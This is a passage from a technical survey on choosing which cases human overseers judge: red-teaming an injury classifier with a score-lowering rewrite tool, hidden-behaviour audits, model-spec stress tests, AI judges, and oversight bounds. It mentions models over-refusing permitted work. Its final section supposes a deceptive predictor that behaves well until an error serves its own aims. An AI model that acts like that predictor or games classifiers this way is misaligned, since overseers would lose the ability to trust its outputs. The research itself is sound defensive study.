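2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score.

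Labellers had to check the attacks, and they found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites.

The researchers then chose the strictest blocking threshold at which people still judged filtered continuations about as good as unfiltered ones. The final classifier blocked anything that scored above 0.18%. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples, which did little damage because the story generator could try again. A filter on refund decisions couldn't be this strict if that meant blocking a quarter of the correct ones.

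| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took twice as long, but the classifier missed as many injuries in ordinary examples as before. This is weak evidence that the true miss rate stayed the same. With 2 misses, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could easily have halved without the test detecting it.

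Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the project, later called its original announcement too positive. It suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. After publication, one researcher used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

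The instructions were part of the cause. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character only hints at a killing the day before. The contractors were therefore partly testing the limits of the definition of injury instead of looking for clear failures. The researchers also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. Redwood recommends rewarding contractors for the worst failures they can find and retraining much more often.

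### Scenarios that models write and judge

Language models can now write most of the test cases. In *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, a language model writes 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear. The pipeline turns each scenario into an opening message with possible follow-ups, then holds a short conversation with a model instructed to show the behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines handwritten scenarios with the output of two automated tools, Bloom and Petri, and tests 24 models from nine providers.

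People now read a much smaller share of this material than in 2022, when human labellers judged all of Ziegler and colleagues' training and test examples. The assistant's overseer would need 30 days to read 3,000 scenarios for a single behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a panel of language models scores Petri's conversations for the behaviour being tested and for the scenario's realism. The results can depend on the context given to the automated auditor, so a low failure rate may partly result from inadequate context.

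Model judges are a reasonable substitute for human judges when the right answer is already known, provided people check a random sample of their verdicts. But in the scarf example, a model judge can only guess what the overseer would say.

### Requests that set two values against each other

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave as the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present a suite of tests for how well models follow it. Such tests take the document as given and look for failures. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems in the document itself:

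1. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
2. A model then wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user leans towards one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios, including a subset of about 300,000 that were distinct enough to draw different responses.
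3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. It then placed every model's response on the scale.
5. A program calculated the disagreement, kept the scenarios with a high score, and removed near-duplicates. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across the twelve models.
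6. Three language models checked samples of the OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, and the researchers examined selected cases themselves.

For a request $x$ that sets value $v_1$ against value $v_2$, the disagreement among a group of models $M$ is

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\big),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. The cutoff was 1.5. Six models at 5 and six at 2 would just reach it. If eleven models give the same score, the twelfth can reach it only from the opposite end of the scale, so the filter misses most lone dissenters.

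The compliance check covered five OpenAI models and 1,000 random scenarios from each group. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | All scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the 5 OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| All five answers fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

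Zhang and colleagues treat a failure by all five models as a sign of a flaw in the Model Spec. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. In a finer breakdown, all five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. An overseer who reads 100 scenarios would find about ten of these failures if the scenarios were those with the most disagreement, and about one if they were chosen at random.

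The link is useful for choosing what to read, but it doesn't show how many flaws the document has. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Difficult topics may also cause both the disagreement and the failures without any flaw in the rules. Some of the high-disagreement cases were plain mistakes, such as refusing to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where they are an ordinary feature. Those models need better training rather than a change to the rule.

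Disagreement between the judges can point to a particular gap in the rules. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another objected that the omissions made it inaccurate. The Model Spec could settle this by stating whether leaving out established science violates the rule on factual accuracy.

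### When models agree

Zhang and colleagues' method is a form of query by committee that uses models trained to follow a written rule instead of reward models fitted to the same labels. The twelve-model committee fits this description only loosely, because the models come from companies with different rules and their disagreement may simply reflect that. The five OpenAI models are a better committee, and their disagreement was the stronger predictor of failure. However, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that the public doesn't know which version of the Model Spec each model learned from.

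Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this breaks the Model Spec's rule about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, while others might say the refusal is right and the rule is too broad. The overseer should probably see the case either way, but a disagreement score would never select it because the models all responded the same way.

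Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

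In the same test, at least one of the 15 models was right on all but 1.6% of the questions, while the majority vote was wrong on 15.7%. Sending a person every question with any dissent would therefore have caught about nine-tenths of the majority's errors. But that could be a great many questions, and a cutoff like 1.5 would discard many of those with only one dissenter. The test questions also had known answers, unlike questions about a disputed rule.

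Agreement between models is better evidence of a clear rule when the models come from different developers, read the rule as text, and cite the same passage. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use models from different vendors because models from one family share biases. The overseer should still judge a random sample of the unanimous cases. If the overseer rejects none of the answers in a sample of 300, the rate of shared errors is probably below 1%.

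Searching the text of the rules directly can also find conflicts on which models agree. Xie and colleagues divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related ones. They compared only rules with equal authority, because the Model Spec already specifies which rule prevails when authority differs. Claude Opus 5 then looked for conflicts within each group. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply and no answer satisfies both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

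This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed 5 as real conflicts. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed into another program. One rule forbids comments in such output, and another requires the assistant to point out false premises. When the researchers asked the same model for conflicts without requiring these arguments, it reported 221, of which 3 were real, so the reviewers had to read about 74 candidates for each real conflict instead of fewer than 3. The method can still miss conflicts that the verifying model doesn't notice.

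### A verdict, a reason or a new rule

For the scarf, the overseer could give a verdict, such as "give her store credit". This settles one request and provides a training example, but it doesn't show which facts mattered. The overseer could instead give a reason, such as "her aunt shouldn't find out", which shows that the verdict would be the same for a gift from a friend but might change if the aunt had asked for the return herself. The overseer could also amend the rule to cover all such requests: "Refund returned gifts as store credit to the recipient, unless the giver asks for the return."

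*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how a legal precedent provides both a rule for later cases, in its holding, and an example of how to apply that rule, in its facts. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) applies this to AI systems by proposing an "AI Court" and a repository of its past rulings to guide new cases. Courts also follow earlier rulings to keep the law predictable, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses this practice as a way to limit ambiguity when applying rules to new cases.

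For a gap in the rules, the overseer should ideally return a verdict, a reason, and an amended rule. The developer can put the amended rule in the document with the reason beside it, and save the scarf case and its verdict as a test. If a later edit makes the assistant credit the aunt's card again, the test will fail. An ordinary failure, such as the leaked bank details, needs only a verdict because the rule already exists.

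A wrong amendment to a rule does more damage than a wrong verdict because it affects every case the rule covers. The overseer has seen only one case, involving a scarf, but the new rule would also cover a €2,000 watch. Before adopting the new rule, the developer should construct a few similar cases where the old and new rules give different results and show these cases to the overseer.

A language model can draft the wording, but a person should review it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for AI agents. Both people and AI systems reviewed 139 changes containing AI-written instructions, and in 109 of them (78%) the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person raised. Complaints that an instruction was unnecessary or went too far came almost entirely from people. The study covers what AI reviewers raised in practice, so a system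 built to review instructions might do better.

### Whether one ruling settles other cases

The best evidence that rulings carry over comes from Berlin and Swanda, who work on content moderation at Cisco. They wrote a long definition for each category of harmful content (over 300 lines for harassment). When models from different vendors disagree about a conversation, a program finds the passage in the definition behind the disagreement and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the draft, and the models then label the same test conversations again to check for new errors.

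Berlin and Swanda tested the finished definitions on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that they had not used to refine them. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone in the conversation intended harassment, per 1,000 conversations:

| Model | Paragraph-length definition | Full definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
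| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The reduction for GPT-5.4 Mini is 57-fold. Rulings on other conversations evidently settled many of these, such as hostility towards the AI itself or fiction with no real target. But the models could all be applying a ruling that the overseer would reject in the new case. Corrections to the harassment definition also raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, which is better evidence of accuracy. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that are really harassment with the share of harassment that gets flagged. Some categories had few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment. The experiment also compares whole definitions, so it doesn't show how many other cases any single ruling settled.

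Long definitions work less well for people than for models. On another dataset, three people using the full definition of non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models disagreed on 84. Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where the people's majority answer about intent differed from the models', and found that people often reacted to alarming words without working through the rules.

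More rulings can also create new conflicts. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat under the full definitions. In a random sample of these disagreements, most were ambiguous, and each model cited a different passage from the same document. For example, a rule about slurs could clash with an exception for educational material.

A more direct test would check whether an amended rule predicts the overseer's later verdicts. The overseer could rule on 20 gift returns and approve an amended rule, then judge 100 new returns without looking at the rule. The developer would count how many of the 100 verdicts a model predicts correctly from the amended rule, and how many it predicts correctly from the 20 original verdicts alone. If the two counts were similar, the overseer could skip writing rules and spend the time on more verdicts.

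## What people can answer and what an answer costs

The methods so far mostly assume that every label is correct and takes the same time to give. Both assumptions are less likely to hold under active selection, because it selects cases near the boundary of what the overseer approves, and people often find those hard too.

Suppose the overseer misjudges 5% of the assistant's answers overall, with an error rate of 2% on nine-tenths of them and 32% on the remaining tenth. A random audit would have 5% wrong labels, but if a program picked only from the hard tenth, 32% of its labels would be wrong. Reducing the error on those cases to 5% by majority vote would take about 20 people per case, even if their mistakes were independent.

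Some measurements suggest that selected cases are harder for people. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts judging redacted e-mails tended to be less confident about those with the highest model uncertainty than about those the model rated as high-risk, and their confidence varied more. For *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of look-alike animals, people took almost a second longer to label the images with the highest model uncertainty than random ones.

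*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compares 11 indicators of difficulty across 29 models. Measures of difficulty for a model, including the uncertainty estimates used in active learning, did not always match disagreement among people. So some cases that are hard for a model are easy for a person, and those are the best ones to ask the overseer about.

### Questions that people can answer

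Sadigh and colleagues' driving program could choose pairs that split the possible rewards in half but look identical to the driver. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) traced this problem to the program's selection score, which measures how much of the distribution over reward functions the answer is expected to remove.

Bıyık and colleagues call this method volume removal, and they proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. The method works in practice only because the search usually stops at another pair before it reaches an identical one.

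Their alternative is to choose the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ has the greatest mutual information with the reward parameters $\omega$:

$$I(q;\omega\mid Q) = H(q\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q\mid Q,\omega)\big].$$

This is BALD's information gain, with an explicit model of human error in the second term. Bıyık and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula, so a pair that nobody can tell apart scores close to zero.

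In the driving example, where one trajectory is faster and the other keeps a larger gap by the same number of units, every pair below splits the possible reward functions in half:

| Size of both differences | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 units | 0.5 | 0.000007 |

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in three tasks. Fifteen people took part in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people worked with a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, and rated how easy each choice was from 1 to 7. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In both simulations they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. When they saw the behaviour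 learned with each rule, they significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

However, volume removal is a weak baseline for how easy questions are to answer. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to random questions. Information gain also depends on an accurate model of human error. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts an easy choice whenever one option is much better, but an overseer with three minutes to compare two long contracts may not notice that one contains a ruinous clause. A developer could look for such cases by asking the same question twice or by comparing quick judgments with slower ones.

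### Overseers who cannot tell

Forcing a choice between two similar options produces a nearly random label. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added an "About Equal" button. Write $d$ for the reward difference $r_a-r_b$ and $\delta$ for a parameter that reflects the smallest difference people notice. Their model is

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-d}},\qquad P(b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+d}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(a)\,P(b).$$

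With $\delta=1$, the value they used, a person presses the button 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The button reduced wrong answers in their simulations. Pressing it also suggests that the two rewards are close.

An overseer who answers "I can't tell" because they don't understand either of two contracts gives no information about which is better, though they may work it out later. Huang, Vartanian and colleagues (2016) analysed this situation in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*. In their example, a person sorting web pages into those about basketball and those about other things finds most of them easy, but hasn't decided whether a page selling basketball jerseys counts. An earlier study found that people may put off such cases, see several similar ones, and then suddenly decide how to label the whole group.

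In the mathematical model, the overseer answers "I don't know" to every case in an unclear group. Each new case from the group has a probability $\rho$ of settling the matter, after which the overseer can label all of them. The learning program keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and asks only about cases on which those rules disagree. An "I don't know" leaves the set of rules unchanged. If one of the rules is exactly right and there is one unclear group, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the program reaches the required accuracy after at most

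$$M + M' + \frac{3}{\rho}\ln\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

questions. $M$ is the bound for an overseer who always knows the answer, and $M'$ is the bound for learning the rule on the cases that are already clear. With $\rho=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the last term is 131 questions, more than a day's labels for the assistant's overseer. This is a worst case, and the average wait is only 10 unclear cases. If the unclear group is rare enough, the program can reach its target accuracy without ever settling it.

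This complicates the advice to avoid near-duplicates. A diverse batch might contain one jersey page a week. If the overseer answered "I don't know" to one, a program that had learned to avoid such questions would never show another. After the first such answer, it may be better to show the overseer several similar cases together. But in the model, decisions are final, whereas a real overseer might change their mind about jerseys a month later.

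A random audit can't drop the cases that the overseer couldn't judge. If the overseer approves 95 of 100 random answers and can't judge the other 5, a cautious auditor counts those 5 as failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, compared with 3% if the overseer had approved all 100. A more senior judge could lower this bound by judging only those 5.

### Information per minute

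A budget measured in labels hides the fact that some answers take much longer than others. If the developer has a fixed number of hours, the program should rank cases by information gain divided by expected time:

$$\frac{I(q;\omega\mid Q)}{t(Q)}.$$

Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to judge a case that provides 0.5 bits of information. In the same time, the expert could judge ten 1-minute cases that provide 0.1 bits each, for a total of 1 bit. The short cases are the better choice because they provide 0.1 bits a minute rather than 0.05, even though the long case provides five times as much information as any one of them. The total reaches 1 bit only if the ten cases concern different matters. Ten near-duplicates might provide less than 0.5 bits in total, and then the long case would be the better choice.

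Bıyık and colleagues subtract a question's cost from the information it is expected to provide, instead of dividing the information by the cost. They proved that the program should stop asking when even the best question's cost exceeds its expected information. Subtracting requires deciding how many bits a minute of the overseer's time is worth. At 0.02 bits a minute, the 10-minute case scores 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2) and a 1-minute case scores 0.08 (0.1 − 0.02), so the program picks the 10-minute case, even though ten 1-minute cases could provide twice as much information in the same time. Dividing avoids this mistake when the overseer's hours are fixed, but it doesn't show when to stop.

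Active selection can also save less time than the reduction in labels suggests, because the selected cases may take longer to judge. If selection halves the number of labels but each label takes 50% longer, it saves only 25% of the overseer's time. In *dopanim*, uncertainty sampling reached higher accuracy than random sampling with the same number of labels, but each image took an extra second to label, which offset part of that advantage. An extra second matters if a label takes a few seconds, but hardly matters if it takes three minutes. For long documents or computer code, though, the selected cases could take many minutes longer.

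The developer has to predict how long a case will take to label before anyone has labelled it. The length of the text is a reasonable starting point, and a small model fitted to past labelling times should predict better. The ratio of learning to labelling time counts only what the reward model learns from a label, so a serious incident that takes an hour to understand may still be worth the time.

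### A few good labels or many cheap ones

The developer can also buy cheaper labels of lower quality. If a yes-or-no label is wrong with probability $e$, it carries at most $1-h(e)$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy function from the selection scores. A label that is right 70% of the time carries at most 0.12 bits, so about eight such labels contain as much information as one correct label. If each were a tenth of the price of a correct label, they would be a slightly better buy, provided their mistakes are independent.

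Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this trade-off on question-answering tasks with known answers. A small language model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels, and the correct answers served as expensive ones. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on the cheap labels and then on the expensive ones. An expensive label cost 1 unit and a cheap one 0.1. These are the best average accuracies for each budget on three datasets:

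| Budget | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels | Accuracy, expensive labels at random | Accuracy, expensive labels on the most uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

(The shares are those for random selection.)

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, and buying only expensive ones worked best on a large budget. In between, a mixture did better than either. At a budget of 257, cheap labels made up nine-tenths of the labels bought but only about half the spending. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which cases got expensive labels helped only at that budget, by 2 points. The standard deviations over three runs were 1 to 2 points, so this gain is uncertain.

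A simple prompt with two examples often helped more than selecting which cases to label. It raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 and from 82% to 84% at 1,025. Larger models needed fewer labels. On a general knowledge test, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct examples, because it could already produce most of the answers and the examples only had to teach it the task.

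That last result may not carry over to an overseer's preferences, because the model can't have learned them from general knowledge if the overseer has never expressed them. The cheap labels also came from a model, whereas a developer might buy them from hurried people. In both cases, it matters most whether the mistakes are systematic. If cheap raters always approve politely worded refusals, more of their labels will only teach the reward model to do the same.

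### Sending some comparisons to an AI judge

An AI judge is the cheapest kind of rater. To estimate a failure rate, a developer can use Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula to decide what share of cases people should rate. Training a reward model also requires knowing which of the judge's labels are likely to be wrong.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find them with a reward model:

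1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. The program keeps the labels with strong agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement.
4. People judge comparisons from the region just above those reversals, where the reward model contradicts the label less strongly.
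5. The developer drops many of the doubtful AI labels, repeats each human label four times in the training data, trains a new reward model, and returns to step 2.

On Anthropic's collection of human preferences between assistant responses, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the comparisons, the reward model reached 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel both datasets and trained assistants on the results. These are the assistants' win rates, in per cent, against a model trained without comparisons:

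| Labels | Assistant responses | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random cases | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every case | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. They trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, reversed those it disagreed with (25% for the responses and 20% for the summaries), and treated the result as the correct answers. They did this because wrong human labels were mixed in with the hard cases that their program selects. But real people would sometimes give those wrong labels, so the experiment removes much of the noise that would make this kind of selection difficult, and the 6% is probably too optimistic. It also amounts to about 9,700 labels, or 97 days of work for the assistant's overseer.

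Only part of the gain comes from the choice of cases. In a separate test on the assistant responses, Xu and colleagues kept the selection but stopped dropping doubtful labels and repeating human ones. Accuracy after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 75.0% at the start and 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline only mixed the human labels into GPT-4o's. A fairer baseline would have dropped and repeated labels as the full method does.

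RLTHF can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels will learn these mistakes, so its scores will match the wrong labels and RLTHF will keep them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that the reward model strongly agrees with, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 responses. Even if people agreed with every label in the sample, about 2% of the labels RLTHF keeps could still be wrong.

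### Choosing who answers

Human judges also differ in skill and price. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that the standard method treats all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known projects. They give each judge a reliability $\beta$, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

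$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the judge answers at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the better option. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 1 and the program assigns each an equal chance of being the better one. A specialist with $\beta=3$ picks the better one 95% of the time, which provides 0.72 bits of information. A generalist with $\beta=1$ picks it 73% of the time, which provides 0.16 bits. It is therefore worth paying the specialist up to about 4.5 times as much per answer as the generalist.

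A less reliable judge can sometimes provide more information. If a judge always picks the better of two answers, their choices show which is better but not by how much. A judge with $\beta=0.5$ picks the better answer 82% of the time when the rewards differ by 3 and 62% when they differ by 1, so repeated choices show how large the difference is.

Freedman and colleagues built a planning program that decides at each step whether to act or to ask, and whom to ask. They tested it on 20 simulated problems in which it recommended conferences after asking professors which kinds of paper were relevant. The program did better when it chose the professor than when it got a random one, and better when it asked as needed than when it asked on a fixed schedule. The first comparison favored choosing, because nearly all the useful answers came from one of the three professors. Another answered at random,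 and the third had a reliability of 0.01, which means being right 50.75% of the time when the rewards differ by 3.

The program should ideally choose the case and the judge together. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method that chooses only the judge and draws comparisons at random. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of human feedback, instead give every combination of comparison and annotator a score and pick the highest. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this with D-optimal design and gives each annotator a separate reliability for each topic, since a good judge of legal answers may know little about jazz. The score from the D-optimal formula becomes

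$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that this annotator prefers the first answer. If the two rewards are nearly equal, the most reliable annotator gets the highest score. If they differ clearly, the formula favours someone who would pick the better answer about 92% of the time, because the program can already predict what a perfect judge would say. This is sensible only if the predicted difference is right. When the reward model may be confidently wrong, the developer should prefer the perfect judge.

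The paper includes a proof that choosing both conversations and annotators gives more precise reward estimates than choosing only one of them. In the main theory, each annotator's reliability on each topic is already known. In practice, the developer has to estimate these reliabilities from past labels. With ten annotators and ten topics, there are 100 to estimate, which could take many days of the assistant's labelling budget.

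### Overseers who want different things

These models assume that disagreement comes from mistakes. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that all judges share the same values. Suppose that half the overseers would always make an exception for a late refund and half never would. A reward model without separate reliabilities predicts a 50% chance of an exception and treats the split as label noise. The information gain from another label is then close to zero, so the program stops selecting late-refund cases, although every overseer has a firm opinion about them.

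Estimating a reliability for each overseer makes this worse. With one shared reward, the best fit assigns half of the overseers a high reliability and the other half a reliability of zero. If the split is 60 to 40, the minority counts as unreliable. A program that chooses judges by their estimated reliability will then stop asking the minority, and their views will disappear from the data.

Asking people the same questions twice can help show whether their disagreement is noise or a real difference between them. If people often change their own answers a week later, the disagreement is at least partly noise. If each person repeats the same answer 95% of the time and the group is still evenly split, they want different things or are working from different information. Asking for their reasons would help show which.

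When people keep disagreeing, the developer can model them separately. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) gave one network a separate output for each annotator and selected cases by the uncertainty of the group. On two datasets, this performed about as well as training on every annotator's labels and saved up to 70% of the annotation budget. The network predicts what each person would say, but those predictions don't settle what the assistant should do.

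Liu and colleagues point out that the developer first has to choose what to estimate. The target could be the average preference, a separate preference for each group or person, or a compromise that no group finds very bad. To estimate an average, the program should ask about cases where the average is uncertain, but to find a compromise, it should ask how strongly the losing side would object. If people disagree about a refund policy that must apply to all requests, more labels can't settle the disagreement, and whoever has authority over the policy has to decide.

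Until then, the choice of judge affects the result as much as the choice of case. If 60% of the support team and 20% of the finance team would approve an exception, an audit could report any approval rate from 20% to 60%, depending on who judges the cases. The developer should fix each team's share in advance and assign cases at random within those shares. If each team gets half the cases, the expected rate is 40%. For training, a program can still favour the more reliable members of each team, as long as it measures reliability by how consistently they repeat their own answers, not by how often they agree with the majority.

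## Choosing cases with a predictor that may be wrong or adversarial

Even after choosing who judges the cases, a developer may have little control over which cases they see, because most selection scores come from a trained model. If the model is confidently wrong about a case, that case gets a low score and is unlikely to be selected. At worst, the errors are deliberate. Training favours whatever has predicted well so far, so a program with aims of its own could predict the overseer accurately until an error served those aims. Average results on test sets are little evidence of how such a predictor will behave, so researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever errors it makes.

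### One human answer a day

Paul Christiano gave a precise statement of the problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* on Arbital. A system answers $N = 100{,}000$ questions a day by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer one of them. The questions come from the same distribution every day. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

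Christiano measures errors by log loss. A predictor that gave the actual answer a probability of $p$ loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so it loses 1 bit if $p = 1/2$ and 10 bits if $p = 1/1{,}024$. He assumes that a good predictor exists, and that any predictor whose expected loss over a whole day is within 1 bit of the good one's makes only acceptable predictions. Over any sequence of labelled questions, the system's own predictor must lose at most $R = 10$ bits more in total than the good one. A weighted mixture of predictors meets this condition if the good one starts with a weight of 1/1,024, because the mixture then gives any sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good one gives it.

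Suppose the human answers a random question each day. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all the questions is at least 1 bit higher than the good one's. A random question carries on average 1/100,000 of that excess. The total excess on labelled questions can't exceed 10 bits, so if $B$ is the expected number of bad days,

$$\frac{B}{N} \le R, \qquad B \le NR = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

That is about 2,700 years. (This assumes the predictor doesn't beat the good one on the remaining days. If it did, it would have more to lose.) An error on one question can spoil the day, and a random draw finds that question only once in 100,000 days on average.

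### Hypotheses that a program can list

Choosing the question works far better if the predictor consists of $K$ explicit hypotheses, each a complete rule for predicting the human's answers. Suppose that every hypothesis gives a definite answer to every question and that one of them is always right. Each day the program looks for a question on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. If there is none, they all agree with the right one and the day is good. If there is one, the human answers it and the program discards at least one wrong hypothesis. The right hypothesis is never discarded, so there are at most $K-1$ bad days. With 1,024 hypotheses, that is 1,023 days instead of a million. If the program can always find a question that splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, each answer removes half of them, and $\log_2 K$ answers are enough, which is 10 in this example.

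Sometimes no question splits the hypotheses evenly. Suppose the overseer approves every kind of request except one, and each of 1,024 hypotheses has a different kind as the exception. If all 1,024 kinds arrive every day and the system follows the majority of the hypotheses, it will approve everything and be wrong about one kind. Every question splits the hypotheses 1 to 1,023, and an answer of "approved" removes only one of them. At one question a day, finding the exception takes up to 1,023 days and about 512 on average.

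Christiano had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that he didn't think any method could guarantee fewer than $\min\{2^R, N\}$ bad days, which is about 1,000 here. He would be happy with $2^R$, or with any other bound that doesn't grow with the number of questions.

The rule is simple to learn if someone else supplies the right answers, so the 1,023 days come entirely from having to find the one question worth asking. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) uses the same family of rules, each with a single exception, and gives its Littlestone dimension as 1. This is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when it hears the right answer after every prediction. Such a learner would approve everything until its one mistake revealed the exception.

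### Hypotheses hidden in a network

A neural network has no such list. It gives a probability for each answer without showing which rules contributed to it. In the example, a mixture of the 1,024 hypotheses would give every kind of request a 0.1% chance of disapproval. A network might give the same 0.1% to thousands of other requests because people occasionally press the wrong button. A program with the list could detect that one hypothesis predicts disapproval, but the probability alone is the same in both cases.

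An ensemble gives the developer a short list of candidate rules, but the list may not include the one that matters. If 100 members were random draws from the 1,024 hypotheses, the right exception would be among them about 10% of the time. Real ensemble members also tend to share errors, as Gleave and Irving found for fine-tuned language models.

Christiano considers using the predictor to find its own mistakes. It would generate questions that it predicts it will answer badly, and the human would answer them. If it does answer badly, it improves quickly by training on the human's answer. If it answers well but would have answered some other question badly, its prediction about its own mistakes was wrong. Training can correct that too, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

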